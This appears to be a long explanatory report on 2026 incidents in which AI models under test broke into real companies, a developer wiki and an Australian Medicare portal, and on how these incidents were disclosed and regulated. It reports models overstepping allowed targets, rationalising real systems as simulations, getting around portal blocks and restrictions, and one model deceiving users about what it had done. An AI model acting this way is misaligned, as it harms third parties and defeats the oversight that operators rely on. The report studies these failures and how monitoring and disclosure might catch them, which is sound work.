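An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that the Meta incident "did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and called the problem the "exact same" one that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. Irregular is an interested party, but it was blaming its own test environment, which makes the statement more believable.

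The developers agree with Irregular about the route. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that its models had no need to "hack out" of anything, which is strong evidence against an escape in its case. The evidence for Meta is a short statement without public logs to support it, but nobody with access to the records has contradicted it. Cortright's headline, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company After Escaping Containment During Test*, is therefore wrong if "escaping" means defeating a barrier, although the event was still a containment failure.

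The argument that a contractor's error explains the cases is also partly right. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In July it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). The setups also contributed in other ways. Anthropic's prompts contained a false statement about the internet, and such tests normally include realistic-looking targets, so a model could reasonably assume that one was part of the exercise. In some runs, AISI's faulty prompts led the agent to think, wrongly, that the challenge had no solution within the rules.

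A shared contractor also affects how worrying the number of incidents should be. If three companies report the same kind of breach within weeks, but one firm's setup exposed all three companies' models, the reports count as only one independent warning about test environments. They may still count as three warnings about how models behave in a bad test environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes a version of this argument and places the problem in the "evaluation supply chain".

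The tests also differed from ordinary use because the models had instructions to hack something and ran without the filters that the companies put on their public products. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did. On the sceptical reading, then, testers gave a program hacking tools and a hacking task, told it that everything it could see was a practice target, and forgot to disconnect it from the internet.

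### Are the disclosures advertising?

Some sceptics doubt the companies' reasons for publishing. The Dossier's *The New 'Rogue AI' Panic Doesn't Hold Up To Scrutiny* cites Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency security company Ledger, who called the news cycle "marketing theatre". He argued that having a model "go rogue" had become a sort of test of whether a company was still at the frontier. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' tools. The Dossier also suggests a political motive, arguing that frightening stories help companies lobbying for new rules.

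These motives are plausible, because customers can infer that a model that breaks into companies by itself is capable. But much of what the companies published makes poor advertising. Anthropic wrote that its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities. It also admitted that it had overlooked the first breaches for three months. Meta confirmed its case only after a news report. Raftari (2026) notes in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that Google reportedly chose at first not to disclose a similar case. Companies that considered a rogue model good publicity would presumably have disclosed these cases sooner.

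AISI sells no models, so the charge doesn't fit it well, though it has a reason to show that its work matters, and its report describes the incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. However, GitHub, the website where the agents posted their code, confirmed to AISI that some of the activity had broken the site's rules, so GitHub has its own records of the events. It also has no obvious reason to promote Anthropic's model.

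Publicity of this kind also brings companies unwelcome scrutiny. In a letter to Meta published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), US lawmakers questioned the company's sandboxing, its detection of unusual activity and its decisions to reduce safeguards during tests. On the lobbying, a reader commented below The Dossier's article that a company that slows down alone loses to its competitors, so asking for rules that bind everyone is weak evidence of a racket.

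The companies may still have had self-interested motives, since a firm can profit from a true statement. But a firm that wanted to exaggerate would find it easier to use stronger adjectives than to invent victims, dates and a package on a public registry. The accusation that a disclosure is marketing therefore gives good reason to distrust its tone but little reason to doubt that the intrusion happened.

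### What the models did with an open connection

The same reader's better objection was that faulty containment explains how the model got out but explains much less about what it did next. A model with an open connection doesn't have to use it. Opus 4.7 attacked a company after writing that the company was real. Mythos 5 spent a long time overcoming the obstacles to publishing a package, and Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized from the effort involved that this was no longer an exercise.

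AISI's incident is the best evidence on this, because internet access was on in every run. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. All the models had the same open connection and no contractor's mistake was involved, so neither can explain the difference. However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so an earlier run may have contributed to some of the nine. The faulty prompts do not explain everything either, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

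No comparable rate exists for Anthropic's cases. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the 141,006 are runs in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access. In most of them, Claude may never have found an open connection and so would have had no chance to misuse one.

Anthropic has since moved toward the critics' view. On 31 August it attributed the incidents to bad operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour. On 9 September it published a longer assessment and withdrew part of its July account, in which it had said that its models attacked real targets because they believed these were simulated. Anthropic now wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. The new assessment describes "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and "recklessness", in which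 it keeps trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

The main evidence comes from resampling, in which researchers take the record of a run, go back to a chosen point, change what the model sees there and let it continue. If Mythos 5 had published the package because it thought the internet was fake, clearer signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. Those signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they did not meaningfully change its actions. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. The clues were therefore recognisable, but the original model explained them away during the task.

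The experiment partly supports the sceptics in the case of Opus 4.7. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a clearer prompt might have prevented the damage. The research model kept attacking in most of the re-runs. In July, Anthropic presented that model's original decision to stop as grounds for "cautious optimism", but it now says the decision may have been luck.

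Anthropic also built a simulated challenge whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models always correctly stated first that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems. Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models. METR, the research organisation that took part in the Hugging Face investigation, has agreed to examine the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks.

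### Months without an alarm

The critics also fault the people in charge. The Irish Times' *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026) describes the "scary bit" in its subheading as the designers' failure to account for what their creations could do. Anthropic's records support this criticism. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for an alarm to sound, but none did. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed either.

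The company's first search, done by an AI agent, missed an incident because the transcripts it covered left out one set of runs with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, and found a January breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had tried to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. Its July post had reported three incidents in good faith, but that number was too low, which shows why a company's count of the incidents it has found is only a minimum.

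Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor, like the model, accepted the argument that the internet was simulated. Other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in the company's tests.

AISI did much better, though partly through luck. Its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and the institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. CyberScoop, a security news site, also dates the discovery to 28 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had not built any for the evaluation itself, so an agent that avoided Tor might have continued for longer.

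### Do all five incidents lead to one contractor?

The Dossier claims that the summer's alarm was about five incidents, all of them Irregular's fault. The five are Anthropic's three breaches, Meta's breach and a case in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website. Readers can check this claim for each incident against the companies' own statements.

| Incident | Whose test environment? | Why could the model reach the internet? | In The Dossier's five? | Leads to Irregular? |
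|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Irregular's | Misconfiguration | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Irregular's | Misconfiguration | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, research model | Irregular's | Misconfiguration | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, real website | Irregular's | Misconfiguration | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Irregular's | Misconfiguration | Yes | Yes |
| AISI | AISI's own | AISI allowed it | No | No |
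| OpenAI, Hugging Face | OpenAI's own | Agents exploited unknown software flaws | No | No |

The OpenAI website case is the least known of the five. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 4 August, in the post that also covered its model's part in the AISI incident. Irregular had told the model that it had no internet access, and the fictional target again shared its name with a real site. The model exploited what appeared to be a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for the site. Irregular reported the case to OpenAI on 29 July, although the Dossier describes it as "from August". Two days before that report, Anthropic had notified Irregular of its own breaches, so Anthropic's search probably led Irregular to check its other customers' tests.

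The claim is correct for the five incidents on the list, and later disclosures support it further, since Anthropic's January breach and Google's case also happened in Irregular's evaluations. But it is false for the summer as a whole, because the list omits two incidents that a contractor's error cannot explain. One of them is the only incident in which agents are known to have defeated a working barrier to reach the internet. With those two included, The Dossier could not have written that the evidence supports only the contractor story. Raftari compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cases and avoids this mistake by separating escapes through an exploit from exposure through a misconfiguration.

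"Leads to Irregular" also does not mean "was Irregular's fault". Meta's spokesperson blamed the firm, but The Next Web (2026) observes that Meta's wording, which mentions a misconfiguration first and a model exploiting a flaw second, spreads responsibility between the tester and the model. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and its partner, said that neither had checked the connection properly, and chose to approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. Anthropic had also written the prompt that told its models there was no internet access. OpenAI mentioned a misconfiguration without saying who had made it. According to these statements, Irregular's environment was the common factor, but at least one customer shares the blame for not checking it.

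### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Better records could still settle several disputes. One is whether the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation drove their actions. Anthropic's experiments are evidence against this for Mythos 5, and METR may confirm or correct those findings. Another is what Meta's model did inside the other company. A third is how often models behave this way when nobody has asked them to hack. Anthropic thinks it unlikely in ordinary use, while AISI says it cannot yet estimate the likelihood in other settings. After the first two companies' disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the disclosures did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. AISI's and Meta's cases have since added to the number of incidents but provide little evidence of how often such incidents happen.

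It is also unknown whether these models would have broken through a closed barrier. They did not escape, but they had no need to. Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations run inside its own sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources, though models had exploited various misconfigurations. But in its later simulations, which included tasks that a model could complete only by testing or breaking the boundary, Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to leave its sandbox.

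Other disagreements are about definitions, so publishing every log would not settle them. All of Irregular's cases were escapes if "escape" means getting outside the intended area, but none were if it means defeating a barrier. AISI's agents were allowed on the internet and misused that access, so their case is not an escape in either sense. "The model did exactly what it was told" is true if the instruction was to find the flag by any available route, but false if the instruction included the limits that everyone involved took for granted. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", a phrase that fits both readings because it suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted.

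People who agree on everything else can still disagree about whether the model or the organisation running it should be the subject of the sentence. The letter to Meta states that its model "autonomously hacked" another organisation. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote of the AISI case that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". Both descriptions are defensible, because no human directed the individual steps, but humans had started the runs, removed the filters and supplied the connection. The argument over whether the contractor or the model was the "real" cause is similar. Bouke's formula multiplies the model's attempts by the openness of its surroundings, so neither factor alone is the real cause. Either cutting the connection or using a model that stopped at the first clear sign of a real company would have prevented Anthropic's breaches.

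Whether anyone lost control also depends on the definition. Anthropic found the runs in its July disclosure by looking through old transcripts, so its staff had not known there was anything to stop, and no model had refused an order to stop. That is loss of control if the term includes not knowing what a model is doing, but it falls far short of the *International AI Safety Report*'s standard. AISI's agents also acted for up to three days without their operators' knowledge, and AISI regained control by switching them off.

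## Incidents that surface through reporters, insiders and authorities

Anthropic and AISI disclosed their incidents within about eight days of finding them. Google and OpenAI each knew of a similar incident for weeks without telling the public. Google confirmed its incident when a newspaper asked about it, and Australia's prime minister announced OpenAI's. In both cases, someone other than the developer decided when the incident became public, but the developer still had most of the logs.

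### Google's three intrusions

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into three real companies during a hacking test run by the cybersecurity firm Irregular. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's report. The test's invented target company shared its name with a real one, the internet connection was open by mistake, and the model guessed a password to get into the real company's service. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that web searches for the company's name led the model to other companies' credentials, which it used to enter more systems.

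Irregular told Google about the intrusions at the end of July, probably because Anthropic had searched its old transcripts. Google said nothing in public for about seven weeks, then confirmed the intrusions on Friday 18 September, after the Journal asked about them. Sabin (2026) points out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the only AI labs with no disclosed security lapse.

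Some people outside Google knew about the incident. A Google spokesperson said the company had notified authorities. An Irregular representative, quoted in Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*, said affected organisations had been "contacted as part of the investigation".

Google said it had not told the public because the intrusions had caused no harm and because the episode was comparable to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak, because a company with a bug bounty has invited outsiders to look for flaws, and nothing suggests that these three had invited Gemini. Heather Adkins, speaking for Google, said the model had "acted appropriately" because it stopped each time it realised that a system was real. Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, objected that models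 were going out of bounds and carrying out actual cyberattacks. Both can be right, because Adkins was describing what the model did once it realised a system was real, while Cable was objecting to the intrusions themselves.

The intrusions are confirmed, but there is only Google's word for why the model stopped. Google has named neither the model nor the companies, so outsiders can't ask the victims.

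### A wiki that anyone could read

A similar incident involving OpenAI had surfaced two weeks earlier, but in that case the evidence was public. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Anyone with patience could have checked their work without OpenAI's help, which is rare in this field.

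The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it had considered the posts similar to misbehaviour it had already described in public. OpenAI added that the field had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like a security incident. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* notes that OpenAI did not immediately explain why it had waited for a Reuters story before discussing the episode.

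On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents and six previously undisclosed examples. The framework is voluntary, and Fortune (2026) had already reported doubts among safety researchers about a voluntary approach.

### The Medicare portal, day by day

The delays in the Australian case are the best documented of any incident in 2026, because the government had to publish its correspondence. On 23 November a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out by date.

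An internal OpenAI agent, running without a public model's usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent found a way around the blocks and read internal files.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the intrusion |
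|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets the deputy prime minister and does not mention it | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
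| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer answers a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

The first delay lasted 54 days because neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it only because it was reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face affair. Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government had not noticed it at all, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The incident was on record inside OpenAI by 12 August, but somebody there may have seen signs of it earlier. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* gives the month of discovery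 as August in one place and July in another.

OpenAI is responsible for the next 29 days, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, because a false alarm to a foreign government would have been embarrassing. But during that time the portal's owners did not know about the weakness, so they could not fix it, and anyone else who found it could have exploited it. OpenAI then sent its warning to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

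The government accounted for the last 14 days of the delay. Its staff read the email after a day and a half, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. In the published messages, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

The Australian government and OpenAI each corrected or completed the other's account. Services Australia tested the weakness itself, so we don't have to rely on OpenAI to know that it existed. The government at first understated the extent of the activity. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said contacts with three other official websites appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had found an exposed access key linked to a health reporting system in the state of Victoria and had retrieved settings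 and survey statistics. It added a fourth service, a record of past wildfires, from which a model had inferred database details that were not meant to be public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that any agent had read patients' records. Only its logs and the government's could show otherwise, and the government's forensic inquiry was meant to examine that.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at the hearing. He said OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so more cases may come out.

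### How a newsroom confirms such a report

A tip about an undisclosed incident often comes from one person, who may have misunderstood what happened or may hold a grudge. Careful reporters look for a second person with direct knowledge, meaning someone who read the logs, worked on the response or wrote to the victim. Three employees who heard the story in the same meeting count as one source.

Documents can establish dates and wording that people misremember, provided the reporter can confirm that the documents are genuine. ABC News and Guardian Australia both obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia, and files later given to parliament showed when OpenAI sent it and when the agency's staff first read it. The affected party can check a claim against its own servers, as Services Australia did on 14 and 15 September. Finally, the newsroom puts its specific claims to the company and gives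 it time to reply. This right of reply is fair to the company and also tests the claims, because a company that can show a mistake has good reason to do so before publication.

News stories record the result in a few stock phrases, and each one tells the reader less than it seems to.

The word "confirmed" is of little use to readers unless they know who confirmed what. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, but that did not confirm that the model had defeated a barrier. The connection had been left open by mistake, although Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, used the word "escaped". Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, notes that Google also confirmed details to a second outlet, Ars Technica. The second confirmation makes it more certain that Google said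 so, but it adds no evidence about what the model did. Articles that rely on earlier coverage can also add errors. Complex writes that Google's parent company owns Irregular, while Kerns describes Irregular as a third party.

"Declined to comment" means the company received the question and chose not to answer it. Lawyers often advise silence during an investigation, and some companies routinely decline, so the phrase is neither an admission nor a denial. But the company could have called the story false and did not.

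Readers learn even less from "did not respond", and "did not immediately respond" may only mean that the reporter had an early deadline. On 28 September OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the Wall Street Journal an interview about a cancelled release. Reuters covered the news the same day, in a story CNA carried as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Reuters wrote that OpenAI did not immediately respond, but also reported what she had told the Journal, so OpenAI was not avoiding the subject.

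"People familiar with the matter" are sources whose names the newsroom knows but withholds from readers. They may be engineers who saw the logs, or lawyers, investors or rivals who heard about them. A good reporter describes them as specifically as is safe, for example as "two people who read the incident report".

At the Australian hearing, an opposition politician asked Kwon whether staff had used AI to write the notification email. Kwon said he did not think so but would check. According to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, Guardian Australia reported days later that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the wording and formatting, and that people had checked the result. Guardian Australia cited an unnamed source with knowledge of the details. The source is more likely to be right, because the source had specific information and Kwon was only guessing, but the claim is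 unconfirmed unless OpenAI or a document supports it.

### A cancelled release: GPT-6.1 Astra

The 28 September interview was about GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October. The Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release over safety concerns. This story about trouble inside a lab was far better sourced than most, because its main source was a named official speaking on the record. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

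The official, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also had a problem with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning that it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes her on the trade-off behind this. Developers want a model that does not give up when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on such "laziness", but a more persistent model may also be less likely to stop at a limit.

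OpenAI's statements about whether it will release a product are close to conclusive, because it makes that decision. Its account of the reasons deserves somewhat less weight, because it rests on OpenAI's own tests. Still, OpenAI probably wouldn't abandon a flagship product the day before a developer conference just to look responsible.

Jain described how the model behaved in tests, and the report does not mention an intrusion or an escape. Readers could still infer one, because OpenAI had announced a real containment failure three days earlier. On 20 September, a model in training had got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports both events and includes OpenAI's statement that the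 model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. A post claiming that OpenAI shelved a model because it had escaped would therefore be false, because it would conflate two separate events. Readers could also confuse these two models with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released.

### What the law requires companies to report

A legal duty to report could make the public less dependent on tips. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident and finds that they differ over which events count. Four sets of rules matter most here.

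| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | California's definition |
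| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
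| Does the public see the report? | No | No | No, only anonymised yearly summaries | Not routinely |
| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblower directive | Signatories promise not to retaliate | Protects staff whose work concerns serious safety risks | No special protection; general state labour law |

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets hired, so it is a poor fit for a laboratory's test of a general-purpose model. The Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models but applies only to companies that have signed it. The AI Act itself also requires developers of those models to report serious incidents.

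Neither the Google nor the Medicare incident appears to meet California's definition. SB 53 covers "loss of control" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in either incident. Its deception clause doesn't require harm, but it applies only if a model used deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. No published account of either incident describes anything like that. New York will use the same definition. An earlier version of its law would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

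The Code's cybersecurity category fits best because the model itself carried out the intrusions. Readers could disagree about whether reading file names and aggregate statistics on an old portal is a "serious" breach.

These gaps reflect a disagreement about near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes them by defining incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm". The argument against a wider duty to report is that it would create too much paperwork for companies and for the authorities that must read it. That is a fair objection to reporting every odd chatbot output, but a much weaker one to reporting intrusions into other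 people's systems, because these are few so far and the victims need to know. Google's argument that nothing bad happened is a reason to keep the report short, but a poor reason not to file one.

Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and the Australian government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. But under all four sets of rules in the table, a company could report an incident to a regulator on time and the public might still first hear of it from a journalist.

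### Insiders

Automated monitoring misses a lot, so incidents often become known because a person reports them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in cloud services that run generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. If a company decides not to publish what happened, an employee may be the only person who can tell outsiders.

The law gives some of these employees limited protection. California's protection covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer from another team who happens to see a log must rely on general employment law. It covers reports to authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but not to newspapers. The EU directive protects public disclosure only under certain conditions, such as when earlier reports led to no action. These limits explain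 much of the anonymity in news stories about AI labs. A source who talks to a reporter has usually stepped outside the protected channels, so anonymity is not a sign that the source is inventing things.

Companies also have their own rules on reporting concerns, but these are promises by the same organisation that an employee may need to complain about. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists AI safety concerns among the matters that staff may report, and asks them to speak up even if they are unsure whether something counts as misconduct. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found an explicit channel for escalation or whistleblowing in four (Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI). The frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta did not mention one, though both companies may have such channels elsewhere.

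### Known, estimated, unknown

OpenAI's excuse for its 29-day delay was that it was still checking the facts. Sidhu and colleagues propose a report form that would make this excuse harder to use. The first report includes only what a company can reasonably supply early: which system was involved, how it was being used, who or what was affected, roughly how badly, and the suspected cause. The reporter marks the start, detection and end dates, the number of people affected and the economic damage as "known", "estimated" or "unknown". Later reports carry the same reference number and add the missing information.

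The form also has one field for observable behaviour, where reporters are told to avoid causal explanations, and another for suspected causes. Anthropic could have benefited from this separation in July, when it reported its models' actions together with a claim about what the models had believed. It had to withdraw that claim in September.

On 12 August OpenAI could probably have marked the dates of the Medicare intrusion and its detection as known. It could have estimated the number of patients affected at zero, since its review had found no sign that the agent had opened their records. The honest entry for other Australian agencies would have been "unknown". If Marles had seen that entry, he might have been slower to call the other contacts normal.

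## How to audit a second-hand reconstruction or timeline

Most people learn about an incident from a writer who has pieced together the order of events from other people's statements, not from an incident form that marks each entry "known", "estimated" or "unknown". The writer may have guessed a step, and the finished text dates that guess and states it as confidently as every other step.

### Records, reconstructions and scenarios

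In a chronology built from records, every entry comes from a log, message or document that the writers had in front of them. Hugging Face's technical timeline of the July intrusion is an example. In the extract that skybrian quotes, Hugging Face gives the times of the first and last actions it recovered (02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July), identifies the logs it used and says it sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters. Readers can check other claims against these times. For example, Dubach writes that the campaign lasted roughly four and a half days, which matches the interval between them.

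Someone reconstructing an incident usually has published statements instead of logs, and has to infer what happened in between. Willison posted a timeline of the same intrusion on 7 August, 19 days before OpenAI's full report, so readers can now compare the two. His entry for 20 July, when the companies realised they were investigating the same incident, matches the report. He puts OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face under 16 July, but OpenAI dates it to 17 July. This small discrepancy may be due to time zones.

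AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a well-known scenario, or account of imagined events, about the development of AI. A scenario can be a serious way to think about the future, and it doesn't mislead anyone as long as it is labeled as a scenario. But any event that AI 2027 dates after April 2025 was a guess when it was written, and by late 2026 some of those dates had passed. A cropped screenshot of such an entry could now be mistaken for a record of something that happened.

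Satire can lose its label in the same way. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, cliveoseman (2026) published a spoof news story on NewsBiscuit, *Open AI plays down 'rogue' incident*, with a headline that a real newspaper could have used. The site calls itself "The UK's original fake news", but anyone who shares only the headline omits that warning. Invented scenes can also look like real footage. Lead Stories (2026), in *Prebunk*, examined viral videos of runaway medical robots and found that many were AI-generated and showed no real people or situations.

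The following marks help to tell the three apart.

| Mark | Chronology from records | Reconstruction | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of each entry | An identified log, message or document | Other people's statements, often with links | The writer's imagination or a general argument |
| Gaps | The writers say what they could not recover | "Probably", "must have", or no warning at all | None, because the writer can invent the missing step |
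| Dates | Exact but uneven, with a time zone | Some exact, others only "early July" | Often evenly spaced; some may be later than the publication date |
| Thoughts and motives | Quotations from a transcript | Inferences from what happened next | Statements of fact with no source |
| Corrections | Dated, with the change explained | Sometimes | None, because no record could contradict it |

A hoaxer can imitate most of these marks, since it is easy to invent a time to the minute. The source of each entry is the hardest to fake, because other people can check it.

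Many texts mix the three. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes from the technical timeline and then asks readers to imagine that the model had been Chinese, which he thinks would have caused an international crisis. He labels that passage "Hypothetical" to separate it from the record. If a later writer repeated it without the label, readers might think there had been a Chinese attack.

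### The audit in seven steps

1. Split the text into single claims. Herald Business' *OpenAI's AI models hacked external sites for a week before anyone noticed* has one sentence in which OpenAI's models, during a test on 21 July, escape their sandbox, reach the internet, steal credentials from Hugging Face and hack its servers. The escape, the internet access and the hack are right. The date is wrong, because 21 July is when OpenAI published its statement, eight days after the attack had ended. The credentials need another split, since the agents found some of them exposed on the public internet and took others from Hugging Face's own systems.

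2. Trace each claim to its earliest source. Townhall's *Andrew Yang Says AI Has ‘Polluted’ the Internet With Self-Replicating Code* (2026) covers a television interview in which Yang, a former US presidential candidate, passed on an alarming story. AI bots that "got loose" had supposedly planted code all over the internet that could make other models copy themselves. Yang had heard this from the head of an AI lab, whom he did not name and whom he described as having "this belief". The trail therefore ends with the opinion of somebody whom nobody else can question. It takes a few minutes and no technical knowledge to find this out.

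3. Check that the source contains the claim. The news site NeuronFeed reported that OpenAI and Hugging Face had been "conducting joint evaluation work" when the incident happened, and that both had detected it early. OpenAI's statement describes an internal evaluation, in which Hugging Face had no part until the agents attacked it. The mistake may come from the statement's title, in which the two companies "partner to address" an incident "during model evaluation". A reader in a hurry could think that they had been partners in the evaluation.

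4. Work out when the claim became knowable. Herald Business was relaying a Reuters report, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had learned of the hack only after it was over. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI told Reuters the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. At that point the late discovery was unconfirmed. In August OpenAI's own report confirmed it in outline. An auditor who wrote "unconfirmed" in July and "confirmed" in August would have been right both times. (The headline's "before anyone noticed" was wrong from the start, because Hugging Face had noticed.) If a post contains details that nobody had yet published, its writer either has an inside source or is making them up.

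5. Label each claim as observed, inferred or guessed. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July contains all three. The company had observed how the intruder got in, through two weaknesses in the way it processed datasets. It had inferred from the pattern of activity that the intruder was an AI agent. It then guessed at the model behind the agent, suggesting either a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. The true answer was neither, because OpenAI was testing its own models with their refusals reduced. Hugging Face had said plainly that it did not know which model it was, but a careless summary could have turned the guess into a finding.

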